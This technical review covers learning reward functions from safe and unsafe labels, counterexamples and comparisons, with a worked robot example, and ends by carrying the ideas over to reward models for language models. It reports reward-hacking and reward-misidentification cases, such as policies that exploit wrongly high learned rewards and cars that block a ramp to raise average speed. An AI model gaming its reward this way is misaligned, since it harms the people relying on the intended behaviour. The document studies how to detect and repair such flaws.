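| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least positive scaling and a mask of impossible transitions; at most that mask and changes that keep individual rewards in the same order and zero at zero |

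An optimal expert's policy therefore shows which actions are best but not by how much. The short route could be worse than the detour by 0.001 or by 1,000. Recorded trajectories contain even less information than the policy, because an optimal expert may never visit some reachable states. The reward in those states can be almost anything, as long as it doesn't make leaving the expert's path better than staying on it.

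Data from a maximum-entropy expert narrows down the reward more, because the frequency of each action depends on how much better it is than the others. Noisy comparisons of all trajectory fragments narrow it down the most. They include comparisons between a single step and an empty fragment, which has a return of zero, so they determine even the zero point of the reward. For noiseless comparisons of full trajectories, the exact set of rewards that fit is unknown, and there may be further changes to the reward that preserve the ranking.

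Some of this freedom is harmless. Skalse and Abate (2023) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies in the same order in a given environment exactly when they differ by potential shaping, redistribution over next states and positive scaling. For the robot's three routes, this leaves only the ratio w₂/|w₁|, which measures how many puddles a stretch of detour is worth. Every ratio above −1 is in the cone and makes the detour the best of the three routes, so the choice among these ratios matters only when the robot has other routes available.

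### Why safe and unsafe labels hide magnitudes

It may seem odd that noisy comparisons determine more than noiseless ones. The reason is that the error rate depends on the size of the difference. Under the Bradley–Terry model with noise parameter β, the difference in return follows directly from the probability P that a person prefers the safe trajectory:

Δ = (1/β) ln(P / (1 − P)).

With β = 1, a preference of 73 percent means a difference of about 1, and a preference of 99 percent means a difference of about 4.6. Inferring these differences requires enough repeated comparisons to estimate P, and people's errors must follow this exact pattern. Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise would not reveal magnitudes.

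Because a verifier gives a trajectory the same label every time, it ranks the detour above the short route in every comparison, whether the water is a nuisance or a disaster. No finite Δ corresponds to P = 1, so the weights in the ranking loss keep growing, and their size doesn't measure the danger.

Magnitudes matter as soon as outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the rule forbids slipping instead of entering the wet floor. A dry crossing has a return of 2, the detour 1, and a slip −L. If the robot slips in 10 percent of crossings, the expected return of crossing is

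0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × L = 1.8 − 0.1L,

which is higher than the detour's if L is below 8. The rewards with L = 1 and L = 100 rank the three outcomes identically, so even a full noiseless ranking can't tell the robot whether to cross. Skalse and colleagues single out noiseless comparisons for this reason. Most of the other kinds of data they study are sufficient to find an optimal policy in the same environment. Safe and unsafe labels are weaker still.

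Comparing policies instead of single runs recovers some of the missing information. If the specification allows a slip in at most 5 percent of runs, the verifier labels the policy of always crossing as unsafe and the detour as safe. A reward gives the detour a higher expected return only if L > 8. If an expert also prefers to cross in a building where the risk of slipping is only 4 percent, then 1.92 − 0.04L > 1, so L < 23. Skalse and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, comparisons between probability distributions over trajectories determine the reward up to positive scaling, potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and arbitrary changes to the reward on unreachable transitions.

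### When the environment changes

A reward learned in simulation may have to work in a real building with slightly different dynamics. Skalse and colleagues prove a strong negative result about this. Let T₁ and T₂ be the old and new transition probabilities, R₁ the true reward, and L(s, a) any function at all. There is a reward R₂ that differs from R₁ only by redistribution over next states under T₁, and that satisfies

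E[R₂(s, a, s′)] = L(s, a) under T₂

for every state and action where T₁ and T₂ differ. A learner that can't detect redistribution may therefore return a reward that is perfect in the old environment and arbitrary wherever the new one is different.

Suppose the robot slips in 10 percent of its water crossings in the simulator. The true reward is 0 for a crossing without a slip and −10 for one with a slip, so a crossing is worth −1 on average. A reward of −2 without a slip and +8 with one has the same average, so an expert behaves the same under either reward. In the real building, the robot slips half the time. A crossing is then worth −5 under the true reward but +3 under the other, so a robot that maximizes the other reward seeks out the water.

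The theorem applies to all data computable from action values, including optimal and maximum-entropy policies. It doesn't apply to comparisons of individual trajectories, which gives counterexamples an advantage. If the data contain a slip labelled unsafe and a dry crossing labelled safe, the reward that gives +8 for slipping fails to separate them. This works only if slipping can happen in the simulator. If it can't, the slip is an impossible transition and its reward can take any value.

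The theorem also requires rewards that depend on the next state, but rewards without this dependence can still fail to transfer because of potential shaping. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 1 for entering the wet floor, and a potential Φ of 11.1 there and 0 elsewhere, the robot receives +9 for entering and −11.1 for leaving one step later. The total is 9 − 0.9 × 11.1 ≈ −1, the same as without shaping. If an engineer reuses this reward with γ = 0.8, the total becomes 9 − 0.8 × 11.1 ≈ +0.1, and the robot gains by crossing. No number of demonstrations would prevent such an extreme case, but a penalty on large rewards during learning probably would.

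### When the model of the expert is wrong

The results on policies assume that the learner knows how the expert's behaviour depends on the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines which errors in this assumption are tolerable.

A learner that assumes a perfectly optimal expert tolerates no error in that assumption. One that assumes a maximum-entropy expert can misjudge how random the expert is and still rank all policies correctly, but it tolerates no other mistake. The most robust model is Boltzmann rationality, in which the expert's probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with the action's value. A learner with this model finds the right optimal policies for any expert who takes every action occasionally and the best actions most often.

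None of the three models is robust to errors in the transition probabilities or the discount factor. Skalse and Abate measure the resulting error in the reward on a scale from 0 to 1, where a small value guarantees that a policy trained on the learned reward loses little true return. They prove that the reward error can't be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, however small the error in the transition probabilities or the discount factor.

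Skalse and Abate also show that an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can reverse the inferred reward. A maximum-entropy expert takes the detour 50.025 percent of the time if its return is 0.001 higher than the short route's, and 49.975 percent of the time if its return is 0.001 lower. No realistic number of demonstrations would reliably distinguish these cases. The result is less worrying than it sounds because the proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which Skalse and Abate suggest excluding.

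These are all worst-case results, so they show that a badly wrong reward can fit the data but not that a typical algorithm will choose it. They also concern inference from behaviour, whereas a verifier's labels do not depend on why the expert acted. The cone of separating rewards therefore remains valid even when the model of the expert is wrong.

### When a new counterexample narrows the cone

Adding a failure to the data helps only if it removes some of the remaining rewards. Let d be the difference between a safe trajectory and the new failure. The new condition w · d > 0 removes the rewards in the cone with w · d ≤ 0, which score the failure at least as high as the safe trajectory.

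There is an equivalent test that uses only the differences. If

d = λ₁d₁ + … + λₘdₘ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero,

then w · d is positive for every reward in the cone, and the failure adds nothing. Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, gives the converse: if no such combination exists, some remaining reward violates the new condition. A linear program can check this by minimising w · d over weights between −1 and 1 that satisfy w · dᵢ ≥ 0 for every existing pair. If the minimum is negative, the new failure is informative.

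Here are three new failures for the robot, each compared with the detour. The existing differences are (−1, 1, 0) from the short route and (−1, 0, 0) from the mixed route.

| New failing run | Counts | Difference | Effect on the cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet floor twice, no detour | (2, 0, 1) | (−2, 1, 0) | None, because it is the sum of the existing differences |
| Detour once, wet floor twice | (2, 1, 1) | (−2, 0, 0) | None, because it is twice an existing difference |
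| Detour twice, wet floor twice | (2, 2, 1) | (−2, −1, 0) | Adds w₂ < 2\|w₁\| |

All three runs enter the water twice, but only the last one narrows the cone, from 135 degrees to about 108. That run rules out rewards under which an extra stretch of detour makes up for two puddles. Neither the severity nor the probability of a failure determines how informative it is.

A new failure can also leave the cone empty. If the robot bumps into someone on the detour, the failing run has the same feature counts as the demonstration, so no weights can separate them. This again points to a missing feature or a wrong label.

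### Searching where the remaining rewards disagree

If every remaining reward already scores a trajectory below the safe ones, learning that it is unsafe rules out none of them. If they all score it above some safe trajectory, an unsafe label leaves no reward in the cone. The search should therefore look for trajectories that some remaining rewards score below all the safe ones and others do not.

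An engineer can pick several rewards from different parts of the cone, train a policy on each, and give the verifier the trajectories where the policies differ. This would have found the mixed route, which the loop missed when it used only the maximum-margin weights. The weights (0.5, 1, 0) also separate the short route from the detour, and a policy trained on them takes the mixed route straight away.

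Some theory supports this strategy. Amin and Singh describe the rewards that fit an optimal expert as a polytope, a region with flat sides, and each new environment adds more sides. They show that when the learner can choose only from a fixed list of environments, greedily picking the one expected to rule out the most rewards is within logarithmic factors of the best possible plan. Their guarantee covers environments, not counterexamples, but the geometry is much the same.

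The engineer should compare how the rewards rank trajectories, because comparing raw weights may waste effort on differences in scale or shaping. Disagreement between rewards is an imperfect guide when they are neural networks, since several networks with the same design can all be wrong in the same way about a hazard missing from their training data. It therefore still makes sense to run the verifier on the policy the engineer intends to use.

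### Imperfect demonstrators

Kim and colleagues build a set of possible rewards from a different kind of evidence, a known limit εₖ on how far each imperfect demonstrator's return falls below the best possible. A reward is feasible if every demonstrator stays within their limit under that reward. Each demonstrator adds linear constraints, so the feasible set can only shrink as demonstrators are added.

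Their exact test for a useful new demonstrator mirrors the test for a useful counterexample. A demonstrator with limit ε′ shrinks the set if and only if

ε′ < the largest shortfall that any remaining reward assigns to the demonstrator.

A new trajectory is informative when it rules out a reward that fits the earlier ones. Counterexamples can rule out rewards that score failures too high, and imperfect demonstrations can rule out rewards that score acceptable behaviour too low.

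Counterexamples can therefore show that a penalty is too small, while tolerated lapses can show that it is too large. For example, suppose the goal's reward is fixed at 1 to set the scale, and a demonstrator takes the short route one time in ten and the detour otherwise. If the detour is the best route and the demonstrator falls at most 0.2 short of the optimum, then 0.1 × (w₂ − w₁) ≤ 0.2, so the detour can be at most 2 better than the short route.

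Kim and colleagues tested their method on 20 × 20 grids with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew about only one portal. No single demonstrator was close to optimal, but together the twenty covered all the portals. The error is the gap, under the learned reward, between the best possible return and the return of the truly optimal policy. It fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty, while the error of a maximum-entropy baseline fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

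The method needs a limit for each demonstrator, and a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them gradually. The feasible set still contains the constant reward. Even one counterexample of the same length as a safe run would remove it, because it would add a strict inequality that a constant reward can't satisfy.

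### More environments and more experts

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show exactly what a single maximum-entropy expert leaves open. For an observed policy π and any function v of the state, the reward

R(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′), summed over the next states s′,

makes π optimal and v its value function, where λ is the weight on entropy. With 100 states and four actions, the reward has 400 unknown numbers. The policy fixes 300 of them and leaves one for each state.

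Behaviour reflects immediate and future rewards together, which makes them hard to tell apart. Observing the same preferences under a second discount factor can separate them. An impatient expert cares less about a penalty that comes one step later, so moving the penalty from entering the wet floor to leaving it would change this expert's behaviour. Cao and colleagues prove that the behaviour of two experts with the same reward determines that reward up to an added constant if their discount factors or environments differ enough, a condition they call "value-distinguishing".

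*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this condition into one that a computer can check. The check uses a matrix with one block of rows for each action a. Each block contains I − γ₁T₁(a) and I − γ₂T₂(a) side by side, where T₁(a) and T₂(a) hold the transition probabilities in the two environments. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the full matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

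In a grid world with 100 states, two environments that differed only in the probability that the agent moved at random (0.4 and 0.2) passed this test, and the algorithm recovered the true reward up to a constant. Using two discount factors in the same environment also worked. When the transition probabilities are only estimates, tiny errors can change the rank, so Rolland and colleagues require the second-smallest singular value to exceed a threshold proportional to the estimation error. Cao and colleagues similarly warn that if the equations are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

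If part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the agent's actions, no number of experts can identify the reward up to a constant. But full identification may be unnecessary. Rolland and colleagues prove that the rewards compatible with two experts all produce an optimal policy in a third environment exactly when an expert there would add no information about the reward. In a grid world with random wind, four experts who had experienced different wind patterns were enough for the agent to act optimally under new ones, although the reward remained ambiguous.

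Restricting the reward to a few known features helps too. In a model of a firm's investments with 400 states, the matrix had rank 552 instead of the required 799. Once Rolland and colleagues assumed the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, they could recover it exactly. This may also work for the robot, whose reward also has only three weights, but only if the true reward is a combination of the chosen features.

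All of these results require experts who share one reward and follow the assumed model of behaviour. Changing the environment is probably more practical than finding experts with different discount factors, which are hard to measure in people, and wrong estimates can cause serious errors. For the robot, a good start would be to close the detour in a simulator and watch the expert. If the expert then stays put, we learn that w₁ + w₃ < 0, the same condition that came from labelling an idle run as safe.

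### Choosing one reward from the set

If no more data are available, the engineer still has to choose among the feasible rewards. Kim and colleagues pick the one that maximises the difference in return between the average demonstrator and a baseline policy known to be much worse. A policy that the verifier has rejected could serve as the baseline, but only if it performs badly overall and doesn't just break the rule occasionally.

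Another option is the direction halfway between the two edges of the cone, which for the robot is approximately (−0.92, 0.38, 0). The maximum-margin weights are (−1, 0, 0). Three extra stretches of detour outweigh one puddle under the middle direction, but no number of stretches does under the maximum-margin weights. Both choices are geometrically reasonable, but neither provides any evidence about how bad the water is.

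Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) prove in *Reward Compatibility* that no algorithm can learn the feasible set efficiently when the number of states is large, even if the rewards and transitions are linear in known features. They propose scoring one candidate reward at a time by how far the expert's return falls below the best possible return under that reward. In the linear case, the amount of data needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states. A similar check works for safe and unsafe trajectories, since the margin of a single candidate is easy to compute without mapping the whole cone.

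The engineer can also keep several rewards and treat differences in how they rank routes as a warning. Suppose the robot enters a building where one route has one stretch of detour and the other has four stretches and a puddle. The wet route scores higher under the middle direction, but the dry one scores higher under the maximum-margin weights. The engineer can then simulate both routes and have the verifier check them before the robot moves.

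## Why a separating reward can still train an unsafe policy

Take again the rule that lets the robot cross the wet floor but forbids slipping, with a slip on one crossing in ten. A learned reward gives a return of 1.5 to a crossing without a slip, 1.0 to the detour and 0 to a slip. Both safe trajectories score higher than the unsafe one, so this is a separating reward. But the expected return of the short route is

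0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.35,

which is higher than the detour's. A robot trained on this reward always takes the short route and slips in a tenth of its runs.

The labels rank individual trajectories, but the robot can only choose a policy, and the policy that produces the lucky crossings also produces the slips.

### How large the penalty must be

Let p be the probability of a slip, and let a, b and x be the returns of a lucky crossing, the detour and a slip. The detour wins if (1 − p)a + px < b, which rearranges to

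b − x > ((1 − p) / p) × (a − b).

For the detour to have the higher expected reward, the reward for a slip, x, must be lower than the detour's reward by more than the short route's advantage on a run without a slip, multiplied by the odds against slipping. Here the advantage is 0.5 and the odds are 9 to 1, so the gap must exceed 4.5, which puts x below −3.5. If the robot slipped on only one crossing in a hundred, x would have to be below −48.5.

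Safe and unsafe labels don't push x that low. Multiplying every return by 100 brings the ranking loss close to zero, but the short route still scores higher, 135 to 100. The labels also don't rank the two safe trajectories against each other, so the data don't justify the 1.5. If the reward gave a lucky crossing no more than the detour, any separation between safe and unsafe trajectories would make the detour score higher.

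Comparisons between whole policies, of the kind that Skalse and colleagues studied, can supply the missing magnitudes. But an engineer may prefer a penalty that works for any task reward. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, propose the "Minmax penalty":

min{ R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D / C }

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards for a single step. The diameter D is the longest expected time to the end of a run, over all starting states and policies. The controllability C measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. Each pair of policies has a largest difference, across states, in the probability of ending safely, and C is the smallest of these differences over all pairs. The penalty therefore grows when runs are long or the agent has little control over the outcome.

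If each of the robot's routes is treated as a single step with a reward of 1.0 or 1.5, then D = 1 and C = 0.1, and the formula gives −5. Any reward for slipping below −5 makes the optimal policy safe, but so does −4, because the exact threshold is −3.5. Nangue Tasse and colleagues' theorem also states that every penalty milder than the formula's value makes the optimal policy unsafe, and the robot is a counterexample to that part. The formula doesn't apply if two policies are equally safe from every state, as in a building with two dry corridors, because C is then zero.

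In practice, their agent estimates the penalty while it learns, from the gap between the lowest and highest values it has encountered. Choosing an enormous penalty as a precaution can slow learning. Larger penalties had this effect in a grid world with lava, where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time.

Delay also increases the penalty that the agent needs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers deterministic environments in which a bad action leads to an unsafe state within H steps, after which the agent receives −C at every step (C is now the size of the penalty). At best, the bad action earns r_max for H steps before the penalties begin. A safe action earns at least r_min forever, so it is better if

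C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, C must exceed 1.9 if the violation comes 10 steps later, but 193 if it comes 50 steps later.

### High rewards outside the data

A penalty of the right size protects the robot only in states where the learned reward applies it. Suppose the reward is correct everywhere except on a loading ramp, which one in 1,000 recorded runs used. Taking the ramp has a true return of −5, but the learned reward gives it +3. The average error over the recorded runs is 8/1,000 = 0.008. But the best policy under this reward always takes the ramp, so its regret, the shortfall from the best possible true return of 1, is 1 − (−5) = 6.

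A low average error on the data does not guarantee low regret, because training changes which states the robot visits and moves the policy towards states with high predicted rewards, including those where the prediction is high by mistake.

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a grid world where the learned reward differed substantially from the true one, but agents trained on it did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. In a new environment, the same learned reward would have led the agent to an object that destroys the goal.

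In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested the problem on three simulated robot tasks. They fitted each reward to 52,326 trajectory comparisons and checked it on new comparisons of the same kind. Then they trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success, policy from learned reward | Success, policy from true reward |
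|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In every task, the policy trained on the learned reward earned a higher return under that reward than the policy trained on the true reward, even though it usually performed worse. For feeding, the returns were 277 and 124. The training algorithm had therefore worked, and the problem was the learned reward.

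The feeding robot's mistake came from its data, in which nearly all recorded runs approached the mouth from the front. The signed distance between spoon and mouth therefore predicted success about as well as the absolute distance. The learned reward used the signed distance, so it kept increasing as the spoon passed the mouth and moved behind the person's head. In the reaching task, successful runs happened to involve slightly faster joint movements, and the trained robot folded its arm and spun.

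Removing irrelevant features from the reward's input helped a great deal in the reaching task. In the scratching task, performance improved sharply once the input included a feature for whether the robot had just scratched. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for visiting states outside the reward's training data, but this made performance worse.

Even a correct reward may not prevent this kind of confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right during training and agents learned to run right instead of getting the coin.

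A learned reward can work well for the agent trained alongside it but fail to train a new one. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze finished rewards and trained new agents on them from scratch. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, giving the original agent more training between rounds of comparisons improved that agent but made the new ones worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the comparisons came to consist almost entirely of good runs, so the reward was less useful for training agents that still performed badly. A counterexample loop could have a similar problem if it kept only the failures of its latest, well-trained policy.

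In another test, the agent had to stay in one of two rooms, and the reward network sometimes gave spuriously high values to the room that the data rarely covered. Some new agents went there and earned almost nothing. Averaging five networks reduced these errors, and all the new agents then did at least as well as the original ones. This precaution takes little effort, but the environment in which it worked was very small.

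More recent reward models still achieve high accuracy on comparisons. *Event2Reward* (2026) describes one for robots that distinguishes successful from failed runs of the same task with 95 percent accuracy, averaged over ten tasks. But its accuracy was 92.6 percent when the successful run came first in the pair and 99.3 percent when it came second, so even on familiar tasks its judgments depended partly on the order of the runs, which is irrelevant to whether they succeeded.

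A reward model's accuracy is also a poor predictor of what training will produce. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting improvement was always below 0.4 and sometimes negative.

Their theory partly explains this. They prove that, for a simplified policy trained by gradient ascent, an error in the reward has little effect if the initial policy rarely produces the affected behaviour. A robot that almost never tries the loading ramp may finish training before it discovers the false bonus. The proof requires the initial probability of that behaviour to be exponentially small in the length of training. Longer training or better exploration can make a harmless error dangerous.

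Some reward errors even speed up learning. Training can get stuck for a long time on a mediocre behaviour that is common at first, and giving that behaviour too low a reward shortens the delay. For example, a robot that initially tends to wait at the start might learn the detour sooner if the reward for waiting were too low.

### Patching a learned reward

When a search finds a state with a wrongly high reward, an engineer can lower the reward there without changing it elsewhere. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a procedure called the Alignment Flywheel. Their base reward comes from several small neural networks that compress and then reconstruct states from expert demonstrations. States that the networks reconstruct well receive a high reward. The networks should reconstruct unfamiliar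 states badly, but they reconstruct some of them well, so those states also receive a high reward.

The Flywheel repeats these steps:

1. It samples states, at first mostly near the demonstrations. It then samples more around each flaw it finds and less in regions it has already explored.
2. A verifier checks the states whose reward exceeds a threshold. In the main benchmark, it flags a state if any coordinate lies outside the range in the demonstrations.
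3. For each flagged state, the program proposes a patch that lowers the reward nearby.
4. A regression check measures the patch's effect on every demonstrated state. If any would lose reward, the program narrows the patch, and rejects it if it is still too wide at the minimum width.

The loop ends when the number of flaws has not fallen for a set number of rounds, or after 100 rounds. The verifier in the benchmark detects unfamiliar states, but Malomgré and Simoens point out that these may be safe.

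Each patch j has a centre cⱼ, a width σⱼ and a strength ηⱼ. It belongs to one of the networks, e, which compresses the state s into a short code zₑ(s) and has a weight αₑ(s) for that state. The total suppression is

S(s) = min(1, Σₑ αₑ(s) Σⱼ ηⱼ exp(−‖zₑ(s) − cⱼ‖² / (2σⱼ²))),

where the inner sum covers the patches of network e. The new reward is r(s) − λS(s), with values below zero raised to zero.

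With a single network, λ = 1, and a patch of strength 0.8 and width 0.5, the reward for a puddle at the patch's centre falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The reward for a state whose code is 0.5 from the centre falls from 0.9 to about 0.41, and for one 1.5 away it falls only to 0.89.

Because of the floor at zero, a patch can stop a hazard from being attractive, but it can't create a negative reward. In the opening example, the slip already had a return of 0 and needed one below −3.5, so patching the slip would change nothing, and the engineer would have to patch the crossing itself.

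The regression check is also limited. The program ignores a patch's effect beyond about 3.7 widths from its centre, so a patch passes only if every demonstrated state is at least that far away. If the networks encode a hazard very close to the expert's path, even the narrowest patch fails.

The companion paper *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) applies the same loop to a learned reward over a three-dimensional cube. Patches shrank the rewarded region towards the expert's path while preserving the reward on the path.

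### What the patches achieved

Malomgré and Simoens first tested rules that the demonstrations didn't express. Eight simulated four-legged robots walked through narrow corridors in both directions. The rules required them to stay away from walls, keep near the demonstrated route, walk on the right and keep their distance from each other. With the rule about distance between robots, collisions fell from 1.90 to 0.27 per robot. With the rule about walking on the right, the share of time they spent there rose from 50 to 98 percent.

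They compared the patches with two versions of the distance rule that run during training and lower the reward whenever a robot breaks it. The strict version reached the fewest collisions, 0.21 per robot. At equal collision rates, however, the patches allowed more work:

| Collisions per robot | Throughput, patches | Throughput, graded rule | Throughput, strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3.83 | 3.63 | 3.03 |
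| 0.60 | 3.62 | 3.29 | 2.87 |

Some rules worked less well. The wall rule had little effect under any method, probably because eight robots in a narrow corridor push each other against the walls. Strongly enforcing the lane rule made the robots learn so slowly that no training run reached 50 percent success.

The main benchmark consists of five standard movement tasks, in which the agent received the environment's own reward plus the learned one. It measures performance, not safety. These are the average returns:

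| Task | Environment reward only | Unpatched | Patched | Range check at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 78 | 342 | 341 | 352 |
| Hopper | 3,459 | 3,540 | 3,544 | 3,349 |
| Walker2d | 4,353 | 4,146 | 4,535 | 3,052 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,125 | 10,646 | 11,091 | 9,711 |
| Ant | 2,807 | 3,974 | 4,816 | 2,687 |

The patched reward did better than the unpatched one in four tasks, but the evidence is weak. Each average comes from five training runs, and none of the improvements exceeds about 1.5 standard errors. Malomgré and Simoens also picked the best version of the patches for each task after seeing the returns. In a separate comparison, all five strictness settings gave slightly lower averages than the unpatched reward in both Ant and HalfCheetah.

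The hardest test used a version of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, that earns 10 points for each checkpoint it passes. The new rules limited its speed, tilt and hip movement, but most of the training states broke at least one rule. In this test, the patches could lower the reward of demonstrated states that broke the rules.

| Method | Return | Share of steps that break a rule |
|---|---|---|
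| Unpatched reward | 2.89 | 88.4% |
| Patches | 5.22 | 80.2% |
| Run-time rule, hard | 0.20 | 1.9% |
| Run-time rule, smooth | 1.72 | 1.6% |

The patches helped the robot move forward but barely made it safer. Under the hard rule, it almost stopped moving. Using the patched policy in a third of episodes and standing still in the rest would match the smooth rule's return but break a rule in about 26 percent of steps, assuming that standing still breaks none. Most of these runs covered only about half of the planned training, so the numbers could change.

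Malomgré and Simoens give two reasons why the patches had so little effect. In a related test on Ant, 1,063 patches noticeably lowered the reward for only 21 percent of the rule-breaking states in the demonstrations. The environment also kept rewarding forward progress, however the robot achieved it.

The run-time rules in this study are penalties too, so they don't block any of the robot's actions. In the standard Ant task, policies trained with the hard rule broke a limit in 19 percent of steps when their returns were between 500 and 1,000, but in 64 percent when their returns were between 2,500 and 3,500. As the robot got better at earning the environment's reward, the penalty mattered less.

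### Retrain, patch or enforce?

Retraining can generalise from one failure to every puddle in every building, whereas a patch over one puddle affects another only if the networks give the two similar codes. But retraining can also change the reward where it was right.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) introduces Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), which is meant to get the benefits of both. PBRR starts with a hand-written reward and learns a correction to add to it. In each round, it trains a policy on the current reward, collects comparisons between that policy's trajectories and those of a reference policy, which may be mediocre, and refits the correction to all the comparisons so far.

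PBRR adds two terms to the ranking loss. The first keeps the correction small on pairs that the original reward ranked correctly. The second keeps the correction small on the better trajectory in pairs that the original reward ranked wrongly, so most of the change falls on the worse trajectory. For the detour and the short route, training with the plain ranking loss raised the weight on the detour as much as it lowered the weight on the wet floor, whereas PBRR would mostly lower the return of the short route.

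Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a reward for average speed led autonomous cars to block a motorway ramp so that nobody could merge. PBRR produced policies better than the reference in all four tasks, and it matched or beat every alternative by the end, usually with fewer comparisons. Learning a reward from scratch was less stable, because small changes in the reward caused large changes in behaviour. The comparisons came from a program that had access to the true reward, so the results don't show how well PBRR works with human judgments.

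The method also guarantees that if the trained policy is the same in two consecutive rounds, it performs at least as well as the reference policy under the true reward. The proof assumes error-free comparisons based on the regret of each decision, which doesn't depend on luck. Suppose a slip has a true return of −10, so that crossing is worth 0.35 on average. Crossing then has a regret of 0.65 whether or not the robot slips, so even a successful crossing ranks below the detour. Such labels would rule out the reward that made the short route worth 1.35. A verifier that checks only a run's outcome can't provide them, and the experiments used noisy comparisons of returns instead.

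Enforcing a rule makes the most sense when the rule is easy to check and breaking it is serious. The strongest form of enforcement blocks the action, as when a safety controller takes over from the policy, so it doesn't depend on the size of any penalty. The robot can still get stuck if the reward keeps leading the policy to choose forbidden actions, so fixing the reward is still worthwhile.

*IR³* (2026) compares two ways of training language models to avoid unwanted behaviour. One subtracts a learned measure of that behaviour from the reward, and the other constrains the measure's average to stay below a limit. With the constraint, the penalty rises automatically while the average is above the limit and falls while it is below. The engineer has to choose the limit but doesn't have to guess the right penalty.

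Patches should help most when each judgment is slow or expensive. Malomgré and Simoens measured about 0.4 milliseconds to evaluate a patched reward and almost six seconds to run a vision system that detects body positions. A human review takes minutes or hours. But their experiments used only inexpensive verifiers, so this case is still untested.

### When to stop searching

The rule for ending the loop determines what the engineer can conclude. CEGAL's guarantee covers the policy it returns, not the reward. The Flywheel stops once its search stops making progress, so many flaws may remain. PBRR's guarantee is relative to the reference policy, so it provides little assurance if that policy is unsafe.

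A limit on regret is a more direct target. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that keeps a probability distribution over rewards and selects the demonstrations expected to give the most information about its policy's regret. The engineer can stop collecting demonstrations when the regret is probably below a chosen limit. In a 10 × 10 grid world with two starting states, the method met its target by step 50, and its policy's true regret was zero. A simpler strategy, which queried the state where the expert's action was most uncertain, failed on a smaller example because it queried a "jail" state every time and gained no useful information.

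Whatever the stopping rule, the final test should use runs that played no part in learning the reward. Repeating a test after every round makes it less reliable. If the engineer requires 59 clean runs and tests up to 20 policies that each fail in 5 percent of runs, the chance that one of them passes is 63 percent. Requiring 117 clean runs each time lowers this chance to below 5 percent.

Testing the reward rather than a single policy means freezing the reward and training new policies with different random seeds, as McKinney and colleagues did. Some of these policies should train for longer than the policies in the loop did. The rewards that PBRR repaired worked reliably with new seeds, but much longer training eventually made the policy worse in the task of giving insulin to a simulated diabetes patient. Even ten safe policies out of ten would be consistent with one training run in four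 producing an unsafe policy.

The held-out search should also differ from the one inside the loop, because a search that starts in the same places and uses the same score will probably return to regions the loop has already corrected. If a different search finds a failure and the simulator can replay it, the policy is unsafe and the engineer has a new kind of counterexample. If it finds nothing, the policy may still be unsafe, and estimating its failure rate requires random runs. Once the engineer adds a held-out failure to the training data, that failure can no longer serve as a test, and the next round needs a new search.

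## Learning rewards from the failures of language models

Developers of language models run a loop much like the robot's. They test a model for harmful or rule-breaking outputs, add what they find to the training data and train again. The reward usually comes from a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers fit it to pairs of responses with the ranking loss, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

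Most of the terms translate directly, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) sets out:

| Term | Robot | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | Its position | The prompt and the text so far |
| Action | A move | The next token (a word or part of one), or a call to a tool such as a web browser |
| Trajectory | A route | A complete response, or an agent's whole run |
| Counterexample | A run that enters the wet floor | A harmful or rule-breaking output found by adversarial testing |
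| Verifier | A program that checks positions | A person or another model |

### What carries over from the robot

For plain text, the transitions are known exactly, because the next state is the old text plus the new token. This removes two of the robot's problems. Wrong transition probabilities in a simulator can't cause the reward to fail. And if the rule concerns only the text, no response is safe by luck, whereas the robot's dry crossing of the wet floor was.

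Both problems also arise for agents, because user replies and tool outputs are uncertain, as *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) points out. An agent that deletes a folder without checking for a backup may cause no harm by luck, and a verifier that uses only the outcome would then label the run safe.

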